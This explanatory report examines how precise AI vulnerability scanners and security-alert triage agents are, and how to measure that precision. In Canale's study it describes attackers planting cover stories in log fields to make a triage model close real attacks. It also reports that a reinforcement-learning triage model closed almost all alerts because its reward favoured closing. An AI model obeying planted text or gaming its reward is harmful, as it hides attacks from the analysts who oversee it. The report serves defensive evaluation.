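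Curl's five findings are too few to say much about the model. If 90.6% of the model's findings were real, a project that received five would have about a 1 in 140 chance of getting three or more false ones. Anthropic reported to hundreds of projects, so one or two results like curl's could happen by chance, and few other maintainers write publicly about their reports as much as Stenberg does. But curl is a harder target than most, because many people had already searched it for vulnerabilities.

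wolfSSL, a company that makes an encryption library of the same name, was far more satisfied. wolfSSL already tested its code with many conventional tools and spent thousands of dollars a month on other AI models, but Mythos Preview's findings led to eight catalogued vulnerabilities that all of these had missed. One let an attacker forge certificates, which could make a fake bank website look genuine. Lbath and colleagues put the share of reports confirmed at wolfSSL at 97%. wolfSSL has paid staff and says it fixes a reported flaw in 36 hours on average, so it is better placed than most projects to benefit.

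The curl scan also missed flaws. After Mythos Preview found one vulnerability, a wider effort by curl's community found others. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18, four of medium and 14 of low severity. At least the 25-year-old one was in the code when Mythos Preview searched it. Precision doesn't count missed flaws, so it would have been perfect if all five of the scan's findings had been correct.

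### Sending findings without review

Anthropic created OSS Scanner because human review had become the bottleneck. The scanner sends its reports straight to maintainers who have signed up, and Anthropic recommends it only to teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company's warning that some reports may be "incorrect or invalid".

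The maintainers thus take over the work that the six firms did, which suits some of them. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as people's and sometimes better. He said an engineer can immediately verify a report that includes a working exploit. He called the reports that AI tools produced about 18 months earlier "appalling".

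The 97 findings in the scanner's early test were all of high or critical severity, whereas the scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings in curl as low. This difference may explain part of the gap between 88% precision in the test and 11% at curl, since maintainers are more likely to dismiss a minor flaw as an ordinary bug. Projects with few serious flaws left will probably see results closer to curl's.

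Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). For reviewed findings, from January 2027 the company will publish high and critical flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and other flaws after 45.

### Other companies' programmes

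Most figures from other programmes describe what is left after people have removed the false findings.

| Programme | Published result | Human filtering before the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, findings sent to firms | 94.2% confirmed as real | none by the firms, but Anthropic chose the findings |
| Anthropic, reviewed reports | 25% fixed | yes |
| Anthropic, direct reports | 5% fixed | no |
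| OpenAI, Patch the Planet | 24% fixed (506 of 2,118) | yes |
| Google, Big Sleep | 94% fixed (82 of 87) | reports were curated |
| GitHub Security Lab | 95% fixed | yes, and mostly serious flaws |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 vulnerabilities fixed | not stated |

In *Patch the Planet*, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them, then help write the patches. Maintainers had merged 37 patches when Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) appeared in June, but these included new tests and features as well as security fixes. By November the programme's fix rate was 24%, almost the same as Anthropic's for reviewed reports.

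Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, and GitHub's Security Lab both have fix rates near 95%. Maintainers rarely fix bugs that don't exist, so nearly all of those reports must have been accurate. But both programmes choose which findings to report. Stöckli told Help Net Security that GitHub's researchers usually send reports from their own accounts, answer the maintainers' questions, and help write and test the fix. He credits this combination for the 95% rate, which therefore depends on the researchers as well as the agents.

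Mozilla made 271 fixes in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, but the precision can't be calculated without the number of findings Mozilla rejected. Cloudflare's early results with the model don't give a precision either. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gave neither rate.

Reported precision was as high as Anthropic's in several smaller tests. Lbath and colleagues cite a security firm that confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. They also cite a test on a company's production code in which 94.5% of the reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, were correct. Precision was lower for XBOW on HackerOne, where the companies running bounties judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine.

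RepoAudit's results show how much precision figures can depend on who chose the reports. Lbath and colleagues note that maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it had reported by May 2025. But Li and colleagues found that at least 93% of the C and C++ warnings they sampled from it were false. The projects differed, but the likelier reason for the gap is that researchers seldom send maintainers warnings they don't believe.

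Figma, which makes design software, published a before-and-after comparison of the kind that Anthropic's dashboard lacks. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, Figma's AI code reviewer had a precision of 15%. Engineers then labelled the false positives from eight weeks of code changes by hand. This taught the tool what the company considers harmless and raised precision to 80%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 23. Figma also added an agent that adjudicates findings, but used it to improve recall, which rose by about 30%.

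## Can AI triage of live alerts reach a useful precision?

A tool that looks for flaws in a program can check a finding by running the program as often as needed, because the flaw stays there until someone fixes it. An alert describes a past event, so an AI agent that triages alerts has to rely on what the organisation's systems recorded. Repeating a suspicious login, for example, would show that the password works but not who typed it the first time. The records may not include the command or file that would settle the matter.

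Even complete records may not show whether an alert is a benign trigger. An administrator who copies a customer database at two in the morning may be stealing it or moving it to a new server as planned, and the only proof of the plan may be a calendar entry. Real attacks are also far rarer among NCSA's alerts than real flaws are among curl's reports, so a check on the alerts needs a much higher likelihood ratio to reach the same precision.

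### Judging the alert by itself

The simplest kind of AI triage gives a model the text of the alert and asks whether it shows an attack. *SecAlertBench*, a 2026 test of 16 language models, does this with 8,322 alerts of 241 types from the SOCs of three large companies. The researchers labelled 2,496 of them as attacks. On average the models flagged 79.7% of the attacks and 44.1% of the other alerts, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

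Suppose a SOC gets a million alerts, of which 100 are real, roughly the same share as at NCSA. A model with those average error rates would flag about 80 of the real ones and 441,000 of the false ones, so its precision would be about 0.02%.

That calculation somewhat understates the models' precision, because the benchmark defines attacks broadly. One published example is an attempt to exploit a well-known flaw in the logging program Log4j, where the server responded with an error. Failed attempts like this make up at least 27% of NCSA's later alerts. If 27% of alerts counted as attacks, precision would be about 40%, but nobody would have to act on most of the correct alerts.

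The models also had little information. To protect the companies, the researchers replaced the network addresses with random ones and removed the times. A model therefore could not tell that a scan came from the company's own scanner, the kind of fact that identifies many benign triggers.

### Searching for evidence

A triage agent can look things up before it decides. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a simple one at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. It works in these steps:

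1. Ordinary code summarises the network monitor's log for the half hour around the alert, listing the commonest warnings and the busiest addresses.
2. A model reads the alert and this summary and plans a search. It can choose up to four prepared database queries, write one of its own, and must search the login and system logs for keywords.
3. Ordinary code runs the searches, within limits on the period and the number of rows.
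4. The model summarises the results in a separate call.
5. In another call, the model reads the summary and calls the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round of searching.

In a real SOC, a benign verdict would close the alert and the others would send it to an analyst.

The researchers tested four small models on two sets of logs from a simulated network, one recorded during an attack on a web server and one from a quiet period. They invented the alert, whose full text was "Suspicious behaviour". Each model investigated each set 100 times. Without steps 2 to 4, no run identified the attack, and 34% of runs called it benign. With them, 93% identified it and fewer than 2% called it benign.

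The agent was less useful on the harmless logs. It called them malicious in only 2 of 400 runs but was uncertain in 172, including every run with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. If uncertain alerts go to an analyst, the agent passes on 98% of the attack runs and 44% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The attack was easy to spot once the agent looked, since the logs held 286 failed logins for one user. The 100 runs used the same logs, so they measure a model's consistency, not how it would handle 100 different alerts.

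### How investigations go wrong

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used a more varied sample in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network through Wazuh, a free monitoring system, and took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 (18%) came from an attack. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss or escalate each alert.

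The researchers compared five common ways of organising such an agent. The simplest, which made up to three searches and then decided, did best overall. Others searched step by step, took a majority vote over three investigations, or reviewed their own answers. All five dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. The step-by-step agent dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour, but the agents often treated it as a sign that nothing was wrong and dismissed the alert. Most alerts were harmless, so these dismissals were usually correct. Across the five agents, 937 were correct and 211 were missed attacks.

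Self-review caused more mistakes than it corrected. One agent criticised its own decisions, which corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into mistakes. Another wrote questions to check its decisions and answered them, which corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 132. Both agents reviewed their work in the same conversation, where they could see their earlier reasoning.

Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent called AIDA to avoid these failures. One model gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second, which isn't shown the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the final decision or sends the case back for more searching. AIDA can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It treats an empty result as a gap.

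AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and had a precision of 94.8%, or about 12 false escalations among 1,022 harmless alerts. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 83, far above those of the other alert tests so far. Better searching probably accounts for most of the improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first model did nearly as well alone as with the other two, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the full test, however, the separate judge reversed 31 wrong escalations and no correct ones.

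The simplest agent in the study had a higher ratio than AIDA. Its published scores imply that it escalated only one harmless alert, a ratio of around 600, but it missed 91 attack alerts. AIDA caught most of those but raised about 11 more false alarms.

These results are probably better evidence of how agents fail than of how precise they would be in a SOC, because the sample was easy to sort. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. AIDA caught one of the other five attack alerts. Three of those five recorded scans for running services, and two recorded an intruder gaining administrator privileges, one of the most serious events an alert can report.

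On a second recording with fewer attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with two false escalations among 317. That recording came from the same family of test networks.

### The attacks that disappear

AIDA counted missed alerts, but an attack often sets off several alerts, and a SOC can miss some of them and still catch the attack if it acts on another. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counted both missed alerts and missed attacks. It simulates a company of 200 people with infrastructure like Google's and 35 kinds of log. Earlier stages combine weak signals about the same person or machine into one alert. A model then reads the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and context about the people and devices involved. If it answers "benign" with at least 70% confidence, the alert closes.

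In one two-day simulation, the earlier stages raised 65 true and 49 false alerts and detected 39 of 73 attacks. Canale tried Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, which ran at a low reasoning setting.

| Triage of the alerts | False alerts a day | Attacks still in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 39 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 22 |
| Flash-lite, closing only at 90% confidence and lower risk | 7.3 | 28 |
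| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 30 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 30 |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alerts. The first also closed 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see part of an attack, and removed 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the queue entirely. The second closed 21 of those alerts and removed 12 of the attacks. For either model, the likelihood ratio is about 6 counting alerts and about 7 counting attacks.

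Precision rose from 57% to 88% in a simulation with about 49 attacks a day for 200 people. If only 1 alert in 10,000 were real, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.06%.

None of the models' answers cited an event that was missing from the alert, so their errors came from misjudging real evidence. Local knowledge helped flash-lite, which kept 30% of all the attacks when it had the tables that link people to their devices and 21% without them. Attackers can also influence what the model reads. An automated attacker planted cover stories in fields such as a program's command line and, within eight tries, got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it had previously kept.

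Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage. After ordinary training on labelled alerts, it wrongly closed 36% of the alerts from types of attack it had not seen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised that to between 43% and 86% in six runs. The reward may explain the increase. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and nothing for sending it to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned half a point for sending one to review. Closing an alert therefore earned more points on average whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. Canale could not test this explanation, but nearly every alert in a real queue has less than a 40% chance of being an attack, so a model that fully maximized this reward would close almost everything.

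In the study's safest arrangement, alerts that the earlier stages score as high risk go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if it is at least 90% confident. Over three simulations, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and dismissed none of the other 25 attacks, but it dismissed four attacks in three new simulations.

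With this protection, triage cut false alerts to a third without losing any attacks. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3, half that of the unrestricted model. The whole system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on but only 17% of attacks of other types, and triage cannot recover an attack that raised no alert.

Simulated logs are more complete than most real ones. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which a team of testers played the attackers, Canale's detectors caught the testers only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day. The testers' logins looked like legitimate users' first logins to a machine, which are common.

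### Compared with human analysts

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an agent that AWS built to investigate security incidents in its customers' cloud accounts. They took 129 patterns from past incidents, replayed them in test accounts and had a model write variations, producing 794 cases. Of these, 475 were real attacks and 319 were false alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms.

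The study estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. On these figures, the agent misses far fewer attacks and dismisses about as many false alarms. The likelihood ratios are close, at 3.6 for the agent and between 2.8 and 4.5 for the analysts. But the analyst estimates come from SOC operations. No analyst worked through the 794 cases, and analysts who see a different mix of alerts under time pressure may do better or worse on these cases.

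The agent's weakest category shows what missing records do. When the alert concerned a malicious file, the agent dismissed only 48% of the false alarms. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to having few records of what happens inside a customer's machine. (The results by category add up to about 100 false alarms, not the 85 behind the 73.4%, so the true ratio may be nearer 3.1.)

Other tests have been too small to show whether models can reach the false positive rates that triaging live alerts requires. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 flagged none of the 30 harmless alerts in one dataset, but a model with a 3% false positive rate would do the same about 40% of the time.

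### What operators have measured

A company that runs a SOC can count how many false alerts its system closes, but to learn how many attacks the system closes, someone has to examine closed alerts. The clearest example of an operator doing this is the security company Sophos. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes its system, a conventional machine-learning classifier rather than a language model, which predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation. The classifier learns local context from analysts' decisions, relying mostly on how often they recently investigated the same kind of alert, for the same customer and across all customers.

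Over six months of live use, AACT closed 61% of alerts. Sophos had analysts review a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed, drawn from every alert category, and estimated a false negative rate of 1.36%. For all but two of the false negatives, the same security event had set off other alerts that AACT kept.

In a dataset of 1.2 million Sophos alerts, analysts investigated 34% of those that AACT left for them. Without AACT, the share would have been about 14%, so its likelihood ratio is a little over 3. That ratio is no better than those of several language models above, but AACT's queue is far more precise than theirs would be at NCSA because Sophos had already removed duplicates and filtered the alerts by rule. An investigated alert isn't always an attack. The analysts' decisions are also treated as correct, so the system can learn their mistakes.

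Elastic has published figures on its use of language models to triage alerts in its own SOC, a separate project from its triage of bug reports. At first the agents were given only the alert and the related logs, and their verdicts matched the analysts' in about 60% of cases. Analysts stopped reading the agents' long summaries, which took longer to read than the case took to triage. Elastic kept the same models but added the instructions written for each detection rule, staff records showing who had just joined or was about to leave, and the reasons analysts had given for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days. Agreement rose to 92%.

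The improvement is probably real, but the 92%, like Elastic's 85% agreement on bug reports, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cases were harmless. The analysts also saw the agent's verdict before recording their own, and can now close a case with a button labelled "AI Correct", which makes agreeing the easiest choice.

Vendors' figures have similar problems. Rapid7, which monitors other companies' networks, advertises 99.93% accuracy for the alerts that its AI marks as benign, meaning that 99.93% of the alerts it closed deserved closing. In a queue with 1 real alert in 10,000, a program that closed every alert unread would score 99.99%. Stellar Cyber says that its system closed 64% of false positives and escalated 15% of true positives, but these figures don't show how many true positives it closed. Turcotte and colleagues mostly work for the company that runs AACT, but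 they explain how they looked for its mistakes.

### Ranking and enriching without closing

We can apply the error rates above to the 13,800 alerts a day that remain at NCSA after automatic blocking. About 1 in 7,100 of these alerts comes from a successful attack, and NCSA's nine staff could review about 810 alerts a day.

| Error rates from | Attack alerts lost | Alerts left a day | Share that are real |
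|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlertBench, average model | 20% | 6,100 | 1 in 3,900 |
| SIR-Bench agent | 3% | 3,700 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Canale, Gemini 4 | 36% | 1,400 | 1 in 1,100 |
| AIDA | 3% | 160 | 1 in 87 |
| Tsegai and colleagues' simplest agent | 40% | 15 | 1 in 13 |

With any of the first three, the staff still couldn't read everything in the queue. The last two would make the queue short enough to read in full, if the rates from an easy sample held up on real alerts. Even then, at least 12 of every 13 alerts that people read would be false. Reading them may still be worth the effort, since at 5 dollars a review AIDA's queue would cost about 435 dollars for each real alert found. But the share of real alerts would be well short of the 50% that Axelsson thought people needed to keep trusting alarms.

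A team could instead use the model to rank the alerts and leave them all open. An alert ranked too low then stays on the list, where an analyst may find it when another alert about the same account arrives. The advantage over closing alerts is limited, because people who read 810 alerts a day are unlikely to reach one ranked 5,000th. Ranking is mainly an improvement over leaving the alerts unranked, in which case people read 6% of them and the rest wait.

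Language models have not ranked alerts well when they saw only the alert. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to assign one of four priorities to each of 178 alerts from a laboratory network, in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*. GPT-4o mini placed 83% of the 30 high or critical alerts in the top two levels, but only 27% of the alerts it placed there belonged there, compared with 17% for a random choice. GPT-4.1 ranked more than half of the 30 too low. The models date from 2025 or earlier and got a single short prompt. On the simpler task of separating true alerts from false ones, a conventional classifier had the best overall score.

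Ranking without a language model may work better. In Canale's simulations, a team that examined the ten highest-scoring groups of alerts each day found 46% of the attacks when software combined signals across linked people, devices and services, compared with 25% under hand-tuned rules. A language model could investigate only the top of that list, where attacks are less rare.

An enrichment agent gathers evidence and attaches it to the alert so that a person can decide faster. If this cut a review from five minutes to two, NCSA's staff could review about 2,000 alerts a day instead of 810, and no attack would drop out of the queue. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study complained of missing information that was mostly in the logs, so enrichment could probably save time. At AIDA's cost of about 11 cents an alert, investigating all 13,800 daily alerts would cost about $1,500, compared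 with $69,000 for people to review them.

The evidence has to be good enough to read, as Elastic found, but good evidence also brings the risk that analysts will accept the agent's verdict without checking it. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, people whose alarms were right 90% of the time often did this. An analyst who approves the agent's verdict with one click has in effect let the agent close the alert. Tsegai and colleagues keep a record of each investigation for analysts to inspect, but have not yet tested whether the record helps analysts overrule a wrong verdict.

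Practitioners have mostly kept models in a supporting role. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from Reddit security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The posters most often described using language models to support their decisions, less often for triage under human supervision, and only rarely with full control. They worried about unreliable answers and the time it took to check them. The posts predate the strongest current models, and Reddit users may be keener on new tools than most practitioners. Sophos likewise says its newer AI triage agent leaves analysts in control.

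Some agents add alerts to the analysts' queue instead of removing them. Security Point Break (2026) describes a Microsoft agent that has run in customers' systems since February. When Microsoft's Defender software flags an incident, the agent investigates it, looks for malicious activity that the original alert missed, and adds its own alert to the queue. Such an agent can't hide an attack by closing an alert, and it starts from incidents, where further malicious activity is much more likely than among events in general. But analysts have to review each alert it adds, so its precision must be high enough to justify the extra work.

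## How should a tool's precision be measured before people rely on it?

The simplest way to measure a tool's precision is to run it on examples with known answers and count what share of its reports are real. The result depends heavily on how many of the examples contain real flaws. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, describe nine public sets of C functions for testing models that look for flaws. The share of flawed functions is 51% in one set from the video program FFmpeg, 3.7% in another set from the same program, and about 0.3% in a set from the messaging program Pidgin. Guo and colleagues give 1 flawed function in 500 as an example of the rate in code written by experienced developers.

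### Precision at a chosen base rate

A tester can measure recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) on any mix of examples, then use the earlier formula, πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), to calculate precision at the base rate (π) expected in use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls the result Precision@π. Its example is a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and the table applies those rates to several base rates.

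| Setting | Share that is real | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, first set | 51% | 90% |
| Malicious requests to chatbots | 8% | 44% |
| FFmpeg, second set | 3.7% | 26% |
| Pidgin | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1 flawed function in 500 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 real item in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The benchmark tests whether a model can predict, from innocent-looking early steps, that an AI agent will go on to do something unethical. Half of its sequences are unethical. On that mix, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall (0.839 compared with 0.815). At a base rate of 8%, however, Gemma's precision is 35% and GPT-5.4's is 100%. Gemma missed fewer unethical sequences (14% compared with 31%) but flagged many more ethical ones, and those false alarms matter more when most sequences are ethical. The 8% is the share of chatbot requests that are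 malicious, which the benchmark uses only as the closest available proxy for how often agents misbehave.

Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (*I2C-GRPO*, 2026) trained a small model to triage alerts about denial-of-service attacks. In their test, 29% of the alerts were malicious, the false positive rate was 4.9% and the F1 score was 0.869, which implies a precision of about 88% and a recall of about 86%. If 1 alert in 10,000 were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.2%. Zloof and colleagues also expect precision to be lower in use than in the test.

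### When a test produces no false alarms

GPT-5.4 scored 100% because it flagged none of the ethical sequences. With f at zero, the formula gives 100% at every base rate, even one in a million. But a test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* has the same difficulty with far fewer cases. The researchers split recorded network traffic from two public collections into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two free intrusion detection programs on them. They gave four models the alerts, the traffic and a set of analysis tools, and asked them whether each alert was true.

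| Model | Harmless alerts flagged, first collection | Harmless alerts flagged, second collection | Attacks recognised, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 30 | 52 of 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 30 | 54 of 55 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 50 | 4 of 30 | 51 of 55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 of 50 | 16 of 30 | 47 of 55 |

The paper calls GPT-5's result particularly noteworthy for SOCs. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 raises fewer false alarms than the other three models, but a SOC also needs to know how many it would raise among thousands of harmless alerts. A model with a true false positive rate of 6% would classify 50 harmless alerts without a mistake about 4.5% of the time, so the 50 alerts can rule out only rates above roughly 6% at the usual 95% confidence. If 1 alert in 10,000 is real, a 6% false positive rate means a precision of at most 0.2%. Combining the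 two collections gives 80 harmless alerts, which raises the precision that the test can guarantee only to about 0.25%.

This limit follows from a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true error rate is f, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

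The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − f) ≈ −f, which is close when f is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations, and said it holds for more than 30 cases. The guaranteed precision in the table assumes perfect recall.

| Harmless cases, no errors | Rate could still be | Guaranteed precision, 1 in 100 real | Guaranteed precision, 1 in 10,000 real |
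|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99% | 50% |

Showing that a false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless cases without an error, or about 47,000 if the tool makes one mistake. For GPT-5.4, even 1,000 ethical sequences without an error would show a precision of at least only about 2% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with about 95% at the benchmark's base rate of 8%.

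The cases also have to be independent. The first traffic collection contains only six subtypes of harmless traffic, so many of the 50 harmless alerts may be near copies of one another. A model that judges one copy correctly will probably judge the others correctly too, so the 50 alerts may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

### A trial on real work

Few teams could label 30,000 harmless cases by hand. To learn a tool's precision, though, they can run it on real work and review only what it reports. A random sample of 100 reports gives the precision to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 give it to within about five. A trial could go as follows:

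1. Write down what one item is and what makes it real.
2. Run the tool on everything it would examine in normal use, while people keep working as before and ignore its decisions.
3. Draw random samples of both the reported and the discarded items, and mix them together.
4. Have reviewers judge the mixture without seeing the tool's verdicts.
5. Repeat the trial after any change to the tool or to what feeds it.

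The choice of unit matters because different units can suit different measures. Canale counts precision per alert but recall per attack, so losing one of an attack's alerts doesn't lower recall if another gets through. A team also has to decide how to count duplicates. It can report one precision figure that counts accurate repeats as real and another that counts each flaw or attack once.

Some tools leave certain items unclassified. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, count every unclassified alert as a report, because an analyst has to look at it. An unclassified alert that turns out to be harmless lowers precision like any other false alarm.

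Their study also shows that a trial using only natural data may include no security incidents. A SOC gave them 24.5 million alerts collected over about five weeks at an educational institution, and none came from an incident. On those data, any tool that reported an incident would have had a precision of zero, and nobody could have measured its recall. Teuwen and colleagues replayed ten recorded attacks, which added 616 alerts. Planted attacks are useful for measuring recall, but a team should leave them out of the precision figure, since the tester decides how many to plant.

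Reviewers with little time tend to start with the most severe reports, as the firms checking Anthropic's findings did. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 reports, rating 200 as severe, of which 90% are real, and 800 as minor, of which 30% are real. Reviewing only the severe reports would give a precision of 90%, but the precision across all 1,000 is 42%. Reviewers can still check a larger share of the severe reports if they sample at random within each severity level and weight each level's precision by its share of all reports: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

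### Reviewers who see the tool's verdict

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured how much a tool's opinion affects the people checking it. The tool was a Microsoft agent that triages emails employees report as suspicious, and Bono works at Microsoft. 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a control group saw neither.

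The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, 11 malicious and 82 harmless, although Microsoft had measured its precision and recall at about 80% on large random samples. An agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 malicious emails about 9% of the time. To study how analysts respond to mistakes, Bono had to create some, for example by relabelling malicious emails as harmless and attaching a plausible explanation.

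Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it appeared to have cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. If they had been checking a sample of the emails the agent cleared, they would have found 54% of its misses instead of the control group's 83%, so the agent would have seemed to miss about a third fewer attacks. Seeing the verdict made no significant difference on emails that the agent had wrongly called malicious. The analysts had been told that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which may have encouraged them to trust those verdicts in particular.

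Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reading emails the agent has cleared, since they will mostly agree with it. Skipping those emails may be a sensible way to run a queue, but a team that does so cannot learn what the agent misses.

Reviewers also make mistakes. The control group called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, perhaps partly because the experiment paid four times as much for spotting a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one. If such reviewers checked discards that contained no attacks, they would report about a third of them as attacks. Someone with more expertise therefore has to confirm each supposed miss, much as expert graders settled the correct answers for Bono's emails.

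The same tendency appears outside security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Liu and Gao cite research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, and that asking people to decide before they see its recommendation reduces this. A reviewer of a claimed software flaw needs to know the claim, but the team can hold back the severity rating and the supporting argument until the reviewer has examined the code.

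### Sampling what the tool discarded

Lawyers have a similar problem when software searches a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, by the law firm Hunton, describes a court ruling in favour of an elusion test, in which people review a random sample of the documents that the search left out. The elusion rate is the share of documents in that sample that are relevant.

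Suppose a security tool reports 100 items, of which 50 are real, and discards 10,000. Reviewers check 300 random discards and find nothing real. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the discards could still be real, or about 100 missed items, so the tool's recall could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. At 12 reviews an hour, these 300 reviews take 25 hours. Lowering the limit to about 10 missed items would take 3,000 reviews, or 250 hours.

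*There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from the e-discovery association ACEDS, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discarded ones. They can conclude that between 60 and 810 relevant documents remain among all the discards. The search had already found about 4,000, so its recall was between 83% and 99%, which ACEDS considers easily defensible. The same range would be useless to a SOC whose tool had found 20 real alerts, because 810 missed alerts would mean a recall of about 2%.

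A SOC can get more out of a small sample by drawing more heavily from the discards the tool was least sure about, then weighting the results as it would for severity. It can also check whether the tool had discarded an alert about each attack that comes to light another way, such as through a complaint from an account's owner.

The share of discards that are harmless, which Rapid7 advertises as accuracy, should not be used in place of recall. In the example with 10,000 discards, this share would be 99% even if the tool had wrongly discarded 100 real items. Tsegai and colleagues publish it together with the share of attack alerts dismissed and the share of all alerts sent to analysts.

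ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the items a tool discards can make recall look too high. Suppose people accepted 1,000 reports as real, but only 600 were, and the tool missed another 200 real problems. Recall would appear to be 1,000 out of 1,200, or 83%, when it is 600 out of 800, or 75%. This is another reason to sample the reported items too.

### Flaws the model has already read about

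Language models may also have seen the answers to public test sets during training. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which covers research on language models in security, found this kind of leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes an AI vulnerability finder, argues that standard collections such as the OWASP Benchmark are probably in modern models' training data, and that patterns in the artificial code make them even easier. In the comparison of agents that reread scanner findings, the best agent's likelihood ratio was 12 on the OWASP programs and about 2 on real Java projects. Memorization may explain part of that gap, but the OWASP programs are also much simpler.

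A tester can separate flaws by date. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that break into systems, compares scores on vulnerabilities disclosed before a model's training data ended with scores on later or undisclosed ones. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* made a similar check because its investigation tasks came from public training websites with published solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 69% of questions correctly on the benchmark's own network tasks and 60% on newer network challenges, while GPT-4o scored about 51% and 37%. GPT-5 scored 88% on the benchmark's own tasks and 85% on a different set of four newer challenges.

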